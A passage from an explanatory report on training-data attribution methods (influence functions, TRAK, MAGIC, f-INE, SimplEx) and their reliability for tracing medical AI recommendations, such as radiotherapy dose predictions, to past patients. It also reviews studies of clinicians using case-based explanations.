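| TracIn | Checkpoints and step sizes | One gradient per training case at every checkpoint |
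| Datamodel | The training program | Thousands of training runs or more |
| TRAK | The training program | A handful of training runs and one gradient per training case for each |

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, consider an analyst who has only the final model and the training cases. They argue that it isn't clear how the analyst could determine what a case contributed during training. The analyst can instead measure how sensitive the final model is to the case, by training it a little further with and without that case and comparing the outputs. Further training involves randomness, so the analyst needs to repeat the comparison several times.

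A hospital that buys a network without its training cases can't run the trace itself, so the vendor would have to. Garima and colleagues suggest calculating shortened gradients in advance and searching them when a new case arrives. In principle, a vendor could supply those gradients without the scans and plans, much as UCSD could supply a table of measurements for its RapidPlan model.

### Medical uses so far

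Torda and colleagues used TracIn so that a radiologist could see which training patients most supported the network's outline of a brain tumour. Ordinary TracIn gives each training patient one score for the whole image. The researchers calculated separate scores for the dead core of the tumour, the surrounding swelling and the part that takes up contrast dye, and they ignored pixels for which the network's output was below 0.8. The same approach could give separate scores for the bladder and the rectum in a dose-prediction network.

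In an earlier paper, *Tracin in Semantic Segmentation of Tumor Brains in MRI, an Extended Approach*, Torda, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023) found that, on average, every patient contributed about equally to the outlines of the others. They also trained the network three times with the same settings and compared the resulting lists of influence scores. On a measure where 1 means the same pattern, the average was 0.74 for the tumor core and 0.77 for the swelling, but only 0.49 for the contrast-enhancing part. The researchers suggest that many training runs reach equally good networks by different routes and that no patient matters much more than the rest. If that were also true of prostate plans, a list of the five most influential men would be close to arbitrary.

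Segmentation comes before dose prediction, so if a network draws the contours that a planning model uses, that network's training patients can also affect the dose. Tracing the planning model alone would miss them.

Influence functions have worked better on simpler models. *Attributing Cohen's d* (Snel and Schulz, 2026) studied regressions that estimate a person's age from brain scans or blood measurements. An estimated age well above the real one may be a sign of disease. For each of 40,000 supposedly healthy training participants, the researchers estimated how much removing that person would increase the difference between people with a disease and healthy controls.

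Removing the top 10% raised the standardised difference from 0.67 to 0.87 for multiple sclerosis and from 0.60 to 1.44 for type 2 diabetes. Removing the same number at random changed almost nothing. The people picked out for diabetes had slightly higher blood sugar than similar participants, so some may have had undiagnosed diabetes. The developer of a treatment-planning model could use the same approach to look for old plans that raise the predicted bladder dose across a group of test patients.

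Snel and Schulz could check their ranking against exact leave-one-out results, which are easy to calculate for this kind of regression. The people picked by the two methods overlapped by at least 98.9%. The exact method divides by 1 − leverage, which would usually make little difference here because, with 40,000 people and no more than 1,440 measurements each, the average leverage is below 4%. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the ranking would be accurate for a network with more parameters than patients.

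Researchers have also begun to trace language models' answers to particular words in the training data. In *Correcting Influence*, Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026) compare this to citing a medical case study and report that, on medical benchmarks, their method finds small sets of words that jointly influence a prediction. For a treatment recommendation, such a trace might show that an old record mattered because of the word "frail" rather than the patient's tumour.

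In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to models that read both images and text. They trained two such models to classify findings on chest radiographs as absent, uncertain or present, and traced the answers to regions and phrases in the training examples. When they removed the image from the new case and recalculated the influence scores, the ranking of the training examples tended to reverse, with correlations between −0.80 and −0.56 across the radiographs and two non-medical tasks. The models classified only 43% and 45% of the chest findings correctly, and the researchers say the method still needs stronger validation against retraining.

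A search of one large preprint server found no use of influence scores in dose prediction. The only radiotherapy paper it returned was McIntosh and Purdie's on atlas selection. Medical journals may contain studies that this search missed, including some on models that recommend a drug or an operation. Computing demands alone don't explain the lack of results, since the brain-tumour study had 207 patients, about as many as some planning models train on, and predicting a dose for each voxel is technically similar to labelling each pixel.

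## How far can influence scores be trusted?

Influence scores can help developers find faulty training cases, but the published tests don't show that they can reliably identify the past patients behind a single recommendation. A score predicts how the model's output would change if developers retrained it without a particular case. Researchers test the score by removing cases, retraining the model and comparing the actual change with the predicted one.

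### The retraining test

Removing a single case usually has too small an effect to measure, so researchers tend to remove random groups instead. *RL-IF* (2026), a paper on models that learn by trial and error, uses groups of 4,096 records for this reason. For each group, the researchers add up its members' influence scores to predict how the output for a new case will change. They then retrain the model without the group to measure the actual change.

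Next, they rank the groups by predicted change and again by real change, and calculate the Spearman rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a group's two ranks and *n* is the number of groups,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average over many new cases is called the linear datamodeling score. It has become the standard measure of accuracy, according to *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026).

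The five bladder patients show what this measure leaves out. There are ten ways to remove two of them. The table lists the changes predicted by ordinary influence functions and the real changes found by refitting the line.

| Patients removed (cm³ near target) | Predicted change (Gy) | Real change (Gy) | Predicted rank | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 100 | +0.52 | +6.92 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 and 100 | +0.61 | +6.25 | 1 | 2 |
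| 20 and 100 | +0.47 | +5.78 | 3 | 3 |
| 40 and 100 | −0.22 | +2.25 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 and 30 | +0.21 | +0.57 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 and 20 | +0.16 | +0.56 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 and 30 | +0.07 | +0.13 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 and 40 | −0.53 | −0.62 | 8 | 8 |
| 30 and 40 | −0.62 | −0.99 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 and 40 | −0.67 | −1.04 | 10 | 10 |

The squared rank differences add up to 14, so the rank correlation is 0.92. This correlation depends only on order. The largest real change is 13 times the prediction, and the prediction for the 40 and 100 cm³ patients has the wrong sign. A high correlation is evidence that some cases matter more than others, but a clinician who reads "+0.52 Gy" on a screen would still be badly misled.

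### Two networks from the same patients

Because of training randomness, retraining a network changes it even when nobody removes a case. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom split the error of any influence estimate accordingly:

average squared error = (estimate − average output)² + variance of the output between runs

The estimate is the predicted output of a network retrained on the changed training set, and the averages are over training runs. The first term is the reducible error, which a better method could reduce to zero. The second is the irreducible error, which comes from randomness in training and is therefore the same for every method.

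Suppose that networks trained on the same set of patients predict a mean rectal dose of 21 Gy half the time and 23 Gy the other half. The average prediction is 22 Gy, with a variance of 1 Gy². An estimate of 22.5 Gy then has a reducible error of 0.25 Gy² and an irreducible error of 1 Gy². If the clinic's network predicts 23 Gy, the 1 Gy above the average can't be attributed to any patient.

Vary and colleagues compared this randomness with the effect of changing the training set. For a network that classifies small photographs, the variance between runs was a median of 3.43 times the variance between training subsets. For two language tasks, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39. The ratio for a dose-prediction network could be anywhere in this range or outside it.

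Randomness also makes good methods look bad. For an ordinary correlation, calculated from the values instead of the ranks, Vary and colleagues give the formula

measured correlation = true correlation ÷ √(1 + noise ratio ÷ runs per subset)

With a ratio of 3.43, a perfect method would score only 0.48 if the researchers retrained once per subset, and 0.77 if they retrained five times and averaged. Rank correlations shrink in a similar way. A low published score may therefore be due as much to noise in the test as to flaws in the method. The researchers' remedy is to train at least twice on each subset, estimate the noise from the differences between runs, and correct for it.

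The problem is much worse for one patient than for a group. Suppose predictions vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 Gy, and removing one man changes the average prediction by 0.1 Gy. The developers would need about 800 runs with him and 800 without him for the change to be twice its standard error. For a change of 1 Gy, they would need only eight of each.

### Reshuffling the cases

Common influence scores can change when only the order of the training cases changes. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits in two orders that differed only by a swap of two images of the digit 1. One of these images had a high influence score when it came first and a much lower score when it came second. Over repeated runs, influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all gave inconsistent lists of important cases. The brain-tumour lists that Torda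 and colleagues compared had the same weakness.

Some of the variation in scores between training runs is legitimate, because each run produces a slightly different network and a past patient may have influenced one more than another. But a developer deciding whether to keep an old plan in the training set needs an answer that will still hold after the next retraining.

Panda and colleagues therefore define influence using a statistical test. The test compares the outputs of many training runs that include a case with those of many runs that don't. The case is influential if someone could tell from the outputs which runs included it. The score is the distance between the two sets of outputs, treated as bell curves and measured in standard deviations, with a sign for the direction. Running the test directly would take hundreds of retrainings, so their method, f-INE, estimates the distance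 from gradients collected during one run.

Averaging a case's effect over training runs can hide differences that matter. In one of their examples, removing the first of two cases always raises a model's accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1% in one run out of ten, so the average effects are equal. A developer who retrains once should care more about the first case, and one who trains many networks and keeps the best should care more about the second.

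On a language model with 8 billion parameters, f-INE's scores varied 64% less between runs than those of LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. But stable scores need not be accurate, since a method that gave every patient the same score in every run would be perfectly stable.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how a training case changes the whole distribution of outputs across training runs, including its average, spread and shape. In a small made-up regression, removing one training point shifted the average prediction most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs, so a score based on averages would have missed that point's importance.

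A patient in a planning model's training set could make its predictions more consistent without changing their average. Every training run might predict a rectal dose near 22 Gy with him in the set, while without him half the runs might predict 18 Gy and half 26 Gy. The average would be about 22 Gy either way, but the clinic would have good reason to keep him in the set.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also defend influence functions against the charge that they fail to predict leave-one-out retraining, which they call "not broken, just noisy". They show that common methods can approximate the distribution of retrained outputs well even when no method could predict the result of one particular retraining. As with datamodels, though, this describes the typical network rather than the one on the physicist's computer.

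### Fixing the randomness

Ilyas and Engstrom ask what a particular network would have predicted if certain cases had been left out of its training and everything else, including the starting values and the order of the cases, had stayed the same. The irreducible error is then zero, because only the training data can change the output.

The MAGIC method works backwards through the training run one update at a time, starting with the gradient of the final output. At each update, it calculates how giving slightly more or less weight to each case in the batch would have changed the final output, including through later updates. Adding up these contributions gives the exact influence function for that run, and one backward pass scores every training case.

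MAGIC predicted the effect of removing training data far better than earlier methods did. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from a training set of 50,000 photographs, retrained an image network without each subset, and compared its error on new photographs with the predicted error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

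The comparison is a little unfair to TRAK and EK-FAC, which estimate the average over many runs rather than the result of a single run, and this probably explains part of the gap. But MAGIC's predictions were also close in size to the real errors, whereas theirs were off by orders of magnitude.

To use this method, the developers need the full training recipe, including the starting values, the order of the cases and every optimiser setting. Training also has to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in a case's weight roughly doubles the effect on the output. Many standard recipes aren't smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could fix this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but the trace then omits whatever the cases contributed during those steps.

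Each output needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training. The pass took 15 minutes for the image network. If a dose-prediction network took a day to train, tracing one man's mean rectal dose would take three to five days, and tracing his mean bladder dose would take another three to five. A follow-up paper, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), reduces the computation needed for many outputs. One pass can measure a weighted combination of outputs, and the method estimates all the individual scores from a limited number of well-chosen combinations. These scores are approximate, and the method still requires fixed randomness and smooth training.

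The most important limit for tracing a recommendation to individual patients is that the test removed 500 randomly chosen photographs at a time, or 1% of the total, so it doesn't show how accurate the score for any one photograph was. MAGIC's accuracy also fell when the researchers removed 20% of the data, because the influence function assumes that effects grow in proportion to the weight removed.

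That assumption can also fail for a single unusual patient, as it did for the 100 cm³ patient in the bladder example. A planning network's training set of a few hundred people may include several patients like him. Random subsets of a large photograph collection are a poor test of how well the method handles such patients.

### TRAK and checkpoint methods

Most developers will want a method that needs less computation than MAGIC. One such method is TRAK, and Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analysed each of its approximations mathematically in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*. They found that treating the network as a regression can produce an error as large as the influence itself, so neither TRAK's scores nor their exact ranking is reliable. But cases with a very large influence still get much larger scores than cases with very little.

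Even this separation disappears if the developers shorten the gradients too much. In a simulation with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues divided the low end of the scores for closely related cases by the high end for unrelated ones. A ratio below 1 means that some unrelated cases score higher than some related ones. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influences, 1.42 with gradients shortened to 75% of their length, 0.89 at 25% and 0.42 at 10%.

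The theory gives only limited support for trusting influence scores in dose prediction. Its main theorems cover models with fewer parameters than training cases, but dose-prediction networks usually have far more parameters than cases. The main analysis also assumes that the "related" training case is identical to the new one. No past patient is identical to a new patient, and the separation between related and unrelated cases shrinks as the resemblance weakens.

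Methods that follow the course of training also have errors. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that the largest avoidable error comes from assuming the wrong optimiser. The usual formulas assume that each update is the gradient times a step size. Most modern networks train with AdamW, which also uses earlier gradients and scales the step separately for each parameter.

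Correcting the formula improved the rank correlation in every setting tested, for example from 0.48 to 0.84 on a language model. But for a small image network trained with large steps, it rose only from 0.015 to 0.09. The scores were more accurate with small training steps and for cases used near the end of training, because the approximation error builds up over the remaining updates.

The test behind these figures was also narrower than removing a patient, because Deng and colleagues removed one example from only one update. A dose-prediction network may use each patient in hundreds of updates, so the score could be less accurate for removing a patient completely. They also derived a warning signal that developers can calculate without retraining. It ranked cases by the size of their errors with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89, so a developer could use it to see which scores to distrust.

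### Influential cases that look irrelevant

Even if the scores are accurate, the cases at the top of the list may not have the feature that a person would look for. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this on language models in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on a full set of text and another on the same text without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether influence scores led back to the removed sentences.

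On average, those sentences scored higher than the rest, but the ten highest-scoring sentences were much less dependable. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern, but for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% did. For facts, the figure was at most 35% with one collection of text and 26% with another. A simple keyword search found the reflexives perfectly.

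Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, the list often contained sentences that mentioned only Paris or only France. These may have helped the model learn the fact, so including a sentence without the expected feature isn't necessarily an error. The study also used small models and trained each only once, so it doesn't show how much the lists would change with another run.

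An oncologist therefore can't check a list of patients who influenced a planning model by looking at whether they resemble her own patient. A man with quite different anatomy may have shaped how the network handles the edge of the target, or he may be on the list because of an approximation error, and she can't tell which from his scan alone.

### What the scores are good for now

Developers can safely use influence scores to decide which training cases to inspect first. If a score wrongly flags a sound plan, a physicist loses a few minutes checking it. Panda and colleagues mislabelled 20% of a set of handwritten digit images and ranked the images by self-influence, which is how much training on an image reduces the model's error on that same image. Mislabelled images tend to rank high because the other images don't help the network predict their labels. f-INE and TracIn found the mislabelled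 images about equally well, and both did better than ordinary influence functions and TRAK.

In a planning model, the same ranking could flag swapped contours or a dose map attached to the wrong scan. It would probably also flag correct plans for patients with rare anatomy, so someone should review each case before removing it, as with RapidPlan's outliers.

The scores can also help developers find damaging cases, but not all of them. Panda and colleagues hid 50 biased examples on one topic in a language model's training data. The top fifth of f-INE's ranking contained just over 60% of them, compared with 44% for LESS. Since nearly 40% were further down, a clean top fifth wouldn't prove that the rest of the data was clean. Developers can directly test a decision to remove a suspicious group by retraining the model without it and checking whether the predictions improve.

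A near-zero influence score doesn't make it safe to delete a past patient's record from the training data. He may be one of several similar patients who influence the model as a group, or his record may keep the predictions consistent between runs. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that misidentified data could lead to unfair payment or unwarranted blame. A hospital should not be held responsible for a bad plan just because its patients ranked highest on an untested list of influence scores.

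An oncologist also should not change a dose because of a list of influential training patients. Suppose a vendor tells her that including one man treated in 2019 in the training data raised her patient's predicted rectal dose by 0.8 Gy. If the network's predictions vary by 1 Gy between training runs, retraining it on the same patients could easily change the prediction by more than 0.8 Gy. To check whether including the man raises the prediction on average, the vendor could compare about 13 training runs that include him with 13 that don't. To check his effect on the network she uses, the vendor would have to repeat the original run without him, keeping every random choice the same.

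## Does showing past patients explain a recommendation?

Seeing past patients can help a clinician judge whether a recommendation is reasonable, but it usually doesn't explain how the model arrived at the recommendation. A physicist who sees that a similar man received 24 Gy to the rectum knows that a clinic once delivered such a plan, but not whether the model learned from his record or what it learned. Researchers call showing past patients alongside a recommendation a case-based explanation. Tests of these explanations with clinicians have had mixed results, and in one of them seven of ten oncologists found the past patients confusing or misleading.

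### What a past case can show

In the earlier averaging example, three men with nearly the same anatomy received mean rectal doses of 20, 24 and 34 Gy, and the model predicted 26 Gy for a similar patient. Their plans give the oncologist a precedent, since two of the men received less than 26 Gy. They also show the range of practice, and because one planner got down to 20 Gy, the oncologist has a reason to ask for a better plan.

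The prediction would look excellent to her if she saw only the man who received 34 Gy, and poor if she saw only the man who received 20 Gy. A single case doesn't show where in the range it falls, so it is safer to show several cases or a summary of all of them.

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes an interface that gives such a summary for treatment with fluids, diuretics and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). When the clinician selects a treatment, the interface shows how often earlier clinicians gave it to similar patients. If fewer than 10 in 100 similar patients received it, the interface makes no recommendation. It also shows whether clinicians mostly chose the same treatment for these patients or chose different ones. A planning system could similarly show where a predicted bladder dose falls among the doses of 50 similar men.

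Past cases can also show that the clinic's archive has no good match for a new patient, as the atlas distances in the Toronto system can. If the most similar man in the archive has half as much bladder overlapping the target as the new patient, there is no real precedent for the predicted dose.

### What the old record leaves out

Even if a past patient did influence the recommendation, his record doesn't show which of his features mattered. Bacha and George point out that an influence score can flag a training image without identifying the important part of it. They calculate how the score would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly, which gives a heat map of that image instead of the new one. For a planning model, such a map might show that an old scan mattered because of the patient's artificial hip. Without the map, the oncologist has to guess, and she may well pick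 the resemblance she already thinks is important.

The old treatment may also have been wrong. If a clinic's planners never tried to spare the penile bulb, ten similar plans will match and all be poor. Good outcomes can mislead too. Suppose a model recommends six months of hormone therapy and shows three similar men who had it and were well five years later. The men might have been just as well without the treatment.

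A short list of past patients also can't show how much the other training cases contributed. In the five-patient bladder regression, one man had a weight of 0.44, so his record accounts for much of the prediction. If a network trained on 1,000 men depends on each of them about equally, any two of them account for very little of its prediction. Influence scores could in principle estimate what every training case contributed, but not yet reliably for a single patient.

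### Prototypes

Some networks have a comparison with examples built into the calculation. ProtoPNet, an image classifier, learns a few typical image patches for each diagnosis, called prototypes. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, gives the formula that compares a new image with each prototype:

similarity = exp(−squared distance between the prototype and the closest patch of the new image)

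The network measures the distance between the lists of numbers it uses to represent the patches, not between their pixels. A squared distance of 0 gives a similarity of 1, 0.5 gives 0.61, and 3 gives 0.05. The network then calculates its prediction from these similarities, so a radiologist can see that a mammogram scored as malignant because the edge of a mass resembled a particular prototype. This is a stronger explanation than a similar case that somebody looks up afterwards, because the comparison produced the score.

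Showing prototypes still doesn't trace a recommendation to the training patients, because all the training images helped set the parameters that measure similarity and determine which patches became prototypes. If one prototype came from a woman scanned in 2015, retraining without her might produce a nearly identical prototype from someone else's scan.

The network's prototypes may also mean little to a clinician. *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* applied ProtoPNet to breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, and two radiologists scored five benign and five malignant prototypes. They generally found the benign ones more clinically acceptable. Adapting ProtoPNet to radiotherapy would take further work, because each of its prototypes belongs to a diagnosis, whereas a predicted dose is a number at every voxel.

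### Rebuilding a prediction from chosen patients

*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) describes SimplEx, a method that rebuilds a trained network's prediction from a set of past patients, called the corpus, that the user chooses. The corpus doesn't have to come from the training set, so a hospital could use its own patients to examine a model it has bought.

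The method relies on the fact that the last step of many networks is simple. The earlier layers turn a patient's data into a list of numbers, called the latent representation, and the final layer calculates a weighted sum of those numbers. SimplEx looks for the mixture of corpus patients that comes closest to the new patient's representation. In symbols, it chooses the weights that minimise

distance between (new patient's representation) and (sum of weight × past patient's representation)

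The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Because the final layer only adds and multiplies, the same weights can also combine the predictions.

For example, suppose a network represents each patient with just two numbers, and its final layer is

mean bladder dose = 20 + 3 × first number + 2 × second number

A new patient's numbers are 5 and 2, so the predicted dose is 39 Gy. Two hospitals use the network, and each rebuilds the prediction from two of its own past patients.

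| Hospital | Past patient | Representation | Network's prediction (Gy) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | A | 2, 2 | 30 | 0.25 |
| North | B | 6, 2 | 42 | 0.75 |
| South | C | 3, 1 | 31 | 0.50 |
| South | D | 7, 3 | 47 | 0.50 |

Both mixtures reproduce the new patient's numbers exactly, and both give the right dose:

North: 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 42 = 39 Gy

South: 0.50 × 31 + 0.50 × 47 = 39 Gy

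The two explanations are equally correct, yet they share no patients, and the developers may not have trained the network on any of the four. The weights describe how the trained network represents the new patient in relation to the chosen ones, but they don't show which training data produced that representation.

The doses in the table are also the network's predictions for the past patients, so the physicist can compare them with the doses those patients received. If patient B received 35 Gy, the network overestimated his dose by 7 Gy. Because the network treats him as the patient most like the new one, the physicist would then have good reason to doubt the 39 Gy.

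SimplEx also measures how poor a match is. For a man whose numbers are 9 and 2, the network predicts 51 Gy. The closest match from North is patient B alone, which gives 42 Gy. The distance between the two representations, here 3, is the corpus residual. If the corpus is representative of the training set, a large residual suggests that the network is extrapolating.

Crabbé and colleagues tested the method on a network that was trained on US records to predict death from prostate cancer. Mixtures of about five patients from a corpus of 100 were enough to reproduce the network's predictions closely. They then combined 100 American patients with 100 British ones, who tended to be older and at earlier stages of the disease. The residual from a US corpus identified the British patients more reliably than the other methods compared.

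The choice of corpus can affect whether a doctor trusts a prediction. Crabbé and colleagues examined one British patient for whom the network's prediction was wrong. When they used American patients as the corpus, the mixture contained very similar people for whom the network had been right, which would have reassured an American doctor. With British patients, the network had been wrong about the most relevant one, so a British doctor would have had reason to doubt the same prediction.

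They also tried influence scores as the mixture weights, on images of handwritten digits, and found them unsuitable for rebuilding the network's representation. So a list of influential training cases isn't interchangeable with a SimplEx mixture, even when the mixture is also made up of training cases.

In a survey, ten clinicians saw an example in which the network predicted that a patient called Joe would die of prostate cancer. SimplEx described Joe as a mixture of two past patients, 66% Bill, who had died of the disease, and 34% Max, who had survived. Nine clinicians thought it was important to know which features made two patients similar or different, which SimplEx also estimates. Four thought it was important that clinicians could choose the comparison patients, and five disagreed. The survey didn't test whether the explanation improved anyone's decisions.

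### Ten oncologists and a relapse score

*Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols* (Anjara, Janik and colleagues, 2023) recorded what oncologists thought when they first saw past patients used as an explanation. The model estimated the risk that early-stage lung cancer would return. Its developers held back 200 of their 1,348 patients for testing, and the model was right for 68% of those 200.

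Ten oncologists from one hospital in Madrid took part. Each looked at mock screens for two patients, one straightforward and one complex, and said aloud whatever came to mind. For the straightforward patient, they first saw only the score, a 61% risk of relapse. The researchers then added the explanation, which consisted of a few "influential" patients from the training set and their clinical details. (The paper also describes these patients as having similar characteristics to the new one, and the method selects them by sampling and filtering, not by retraining without them. They may not have been influential in the sense used here.)

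Seven of the ten said that the explanation confused or misled them, and only three understood the method. The most serious misunderstanding was about how many patients the score was based on. The screens showed that it was more than 1,000, but several oncologists thought the score came from the two to four patients they could see. One asked, "was this patient compared with the 2 other patients here or a bigger group". Another said that the conclusion from the whole population mattered and two similar patients didn't.

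The oncologists also judged the examples as doctors would. In the complex case, one rejected the comparison because the two patients had had different surgery and treatment. That may have been a sound reason to distrust the score, or it may equally have been irrelevant, if the model had matched the patients on other features and the example was only one of many. The oncologist couldn't tell which, because the screen didn't rank the features by importance.

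Several participants didn't trust the score on its own, and one said that "only knowing the 61% is not enough". For some, seeing other patients made it more credible that data supported the score. One oncologist found the display clear, visual and simple, and thought it showed well what the patients had in common and how they differed, but said it wasn't very relevant to daily work and would be more useful for research.

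Four of the ten called the system useful in its current form. Six couldn't see it fitting into their working day, though four of those six said they would use it if it changed. They wanted to know which features had raised the risk and how the risk would change with different treatments, neither of which they could learn from a past patient.

The study had no comparison group, and all the participants worked in the same department, with most speaking a second language. A better-designed screen might have prevented some of the confusion. The study is good evidence that a reasonable-looking case-based explanation can give oncologists a false idea of how a model works, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with other designs. Because participants didn't have to make any decisions, it also doesn't show whether the confusion led to worse ones.

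### A marked region or a typical radiograph

A randomised study in 2022 measured the decisions of 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest radiographs, first alone and then with advice they believed came from an AI system. The advice was correct for six radiographs and wrong for two.

The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of two kinds of explanation. One was a box around the part of the radiograph that supposedly led to the advice. The other was a typical radiograph with the same diagnosis, labeled on screen as coming from the system's training set. The table shows the share of readings in which the physician's final diagnosis was right.

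| Advice | Marked region | Typical radiograph |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was correct, physicians did clearly better with the marked region than with a typical radiograph for comparison. When the advice was incorrect, the difference was not significant, but only a quarter of the readings had incorrect advice, so the study could have missed a real difference. Physicians who received incorrect advice were wrong about three-quarters of the time, whichever explanation they saw.

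Part of the gap for correct advice came from a rib fracture, which 64% of the physicians diagnosed when shown a marked region and 46% when shown a typical radiograph. A fracture is small, and marking the region shows physicians where to look. Without that case, the figures are 96.7% and 91.0%, so physicians shown a marked region still did better overall.

Physicians also spent less time on the advice when they saw a marked region, about 19 seconds compared with 23 when they saw a typical radiograph. They accepted the advice faster whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers describe as reliance without verification. A typical radiograph may therefore have encouraged a little more checking, but it didn't lead to more correct diagnoses.

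The physicians' accuracy differed significantly between the two explanations, but their ratings of how useful the advice was did not. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask clinicians what they think, including the SimplEx survey and the interviews with the oncologists in Madrid.

The study can't answer this question for treatment planning. Radiologists wrote the advice and prepared both kinds of explanation, so no model had learned from the radiographs shown. Every physician saw one of the two explanations, so the results don't show whether a typical radiograph is better or worse than no explanation. The task was diagnosis, which can depend mostly on seeing the right spot. A physicist reviewing a radiotherapy plan already has a map of where the dose goes. A past plan would add the dose that another planner achieved for similar anatomy.

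### Other tests with clinicians

Case-based explanations look better in one review. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several, explanations that used examples or medical concepts were associated with both better objective results and better opinions among clinicians. Heat maps and similar methods more often improved clinicians' opinions, but their effects on decisions were less clear.

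This does not necessarily conflict with the 220-physician study, because the two use different categories. The review's example-based group includes counterfactuals, which show how the patient's own image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Good results for counterfactuals are little evidence that showing past patients helps. Ud Din and colleagues also call the evidence methodologically fragile and rate every study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

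By that rule, the evaluation in *Proto-Caps* is at high risk because it had only six participants, but its result is still worrying. The radiologists diagnosed lung nodules using a model's prediction alone, the prediction with scores for features of the nodule, or the prediction with both scores and prototype images. The explanations made the radiologists more accurate when the model was right, but tended to make a wrong diagnosis more likely when it was wrong. If this also happens in planning, an oncologist who is shown a well-chosen past plan could accept a dose that she would otherwise have questioned.

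A broader review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), collected 140 studies, 53 of them on explanations or ways of showing uncertainty. In 38 of the 53, explanations such as heat maps, past cases or confidence scores made the output easier to interpret and improved diagnostic accuracy. In 22, some formats increased mental effort or led users to rely on the system too much. These counts total 60, so at least seven studies reported both benefits and harms.

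These counts combine past cases with other kinds of explanation, so they don't measure how well past cases work by themselves. Most of the evidence is also about diagnosis. Of the 140 studies, 88 were on interpreting tests and images and only 26 were on treatment decisions or planning. Four of those 26 measured effectiveness by patient outcomes. A much more informative trial would give radiation oncologists the same proposed plans with and without past cases, and would include some deliberately poor plans.

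### What clinicians and developers want

*Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who used or built machine-learning systems in areas such as healthcare and recruitment. None used explanations that trace an output to training cases, and most had never heard of such explanations.

A doctor in Switzerland who used a prediction model at work wanted to see cases similar to the current patient, to help decide how far to trust the model, but did not ask for the prediction to be traced to the patients it was trained on. The doctor also said that there was hardly time to look at explanations, and that a back-and-forth exchange with the system was "absolutely unrealistic". A planner who spends hours on one patient might have more time for explanations than someone reading a series of scans,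 but an oncologist who approves the finished plan might not.

Heat maps had left the same doctor unsatisfied, because a highlighted area at the base of the lungs didn't explain why the model had diagnosed a collapsed part of the lung instead of fluid around it. One similar case with the same diagnosis wouldn't explain that either. The doctor would need to see cases of both conditions and know what separated them. For a planning model, the equivalent would be to show one past patient whose bladder received 30 Gy and another with nearly the same anatomy whose bladder received 45 Gy, along with the reason for the difference.

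The developers were more interested in the training data itself, because they spent much of their time finding and correcting faults in it. One who worked in healthcare doubted that a single training case would be informative in a large dataset and wanted to know which collection of data was relevant. In a follow-up, *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) surveyed 31 model developers and found that they generally preferred to trace outputs to groups of cases. They also wanted results to be reliable and stable, which current influence scores for networks often are not.

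Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the main audience for this kind of tracing is developers rather than the people who use a finished model. The samples are too small to show what clinicians in general want, and the researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts. But the conclusion fits what happened in Madrid, where oncologists interpreting one patient's score got little from seeing other patients' records.

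### Asking an expert to check influential records

Past records are more useful when the expert's job is to find faults in the data. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) tried this with intensive care records in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*. They wanted to estimate how well a treatment policy would work for patients with dangerously low blood pressure, without testing it on anyone. The policy would give each patient the most common treatment from the 50 most similar situations in past records.

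They estimated the policy's value from 346 patients' records, divided into 6,863 steps. Each step contains the patient's condition, the treatment given and the condition that followed. For each step, they calculated

relative influence = size of the change in the estimate if the step is removed ÷ size of the estimate

The method estimates the value of a treatment by averaging over similar past situations. The effect of removing one step has an exact formula, so the method does not need the approximations used for neural networks.

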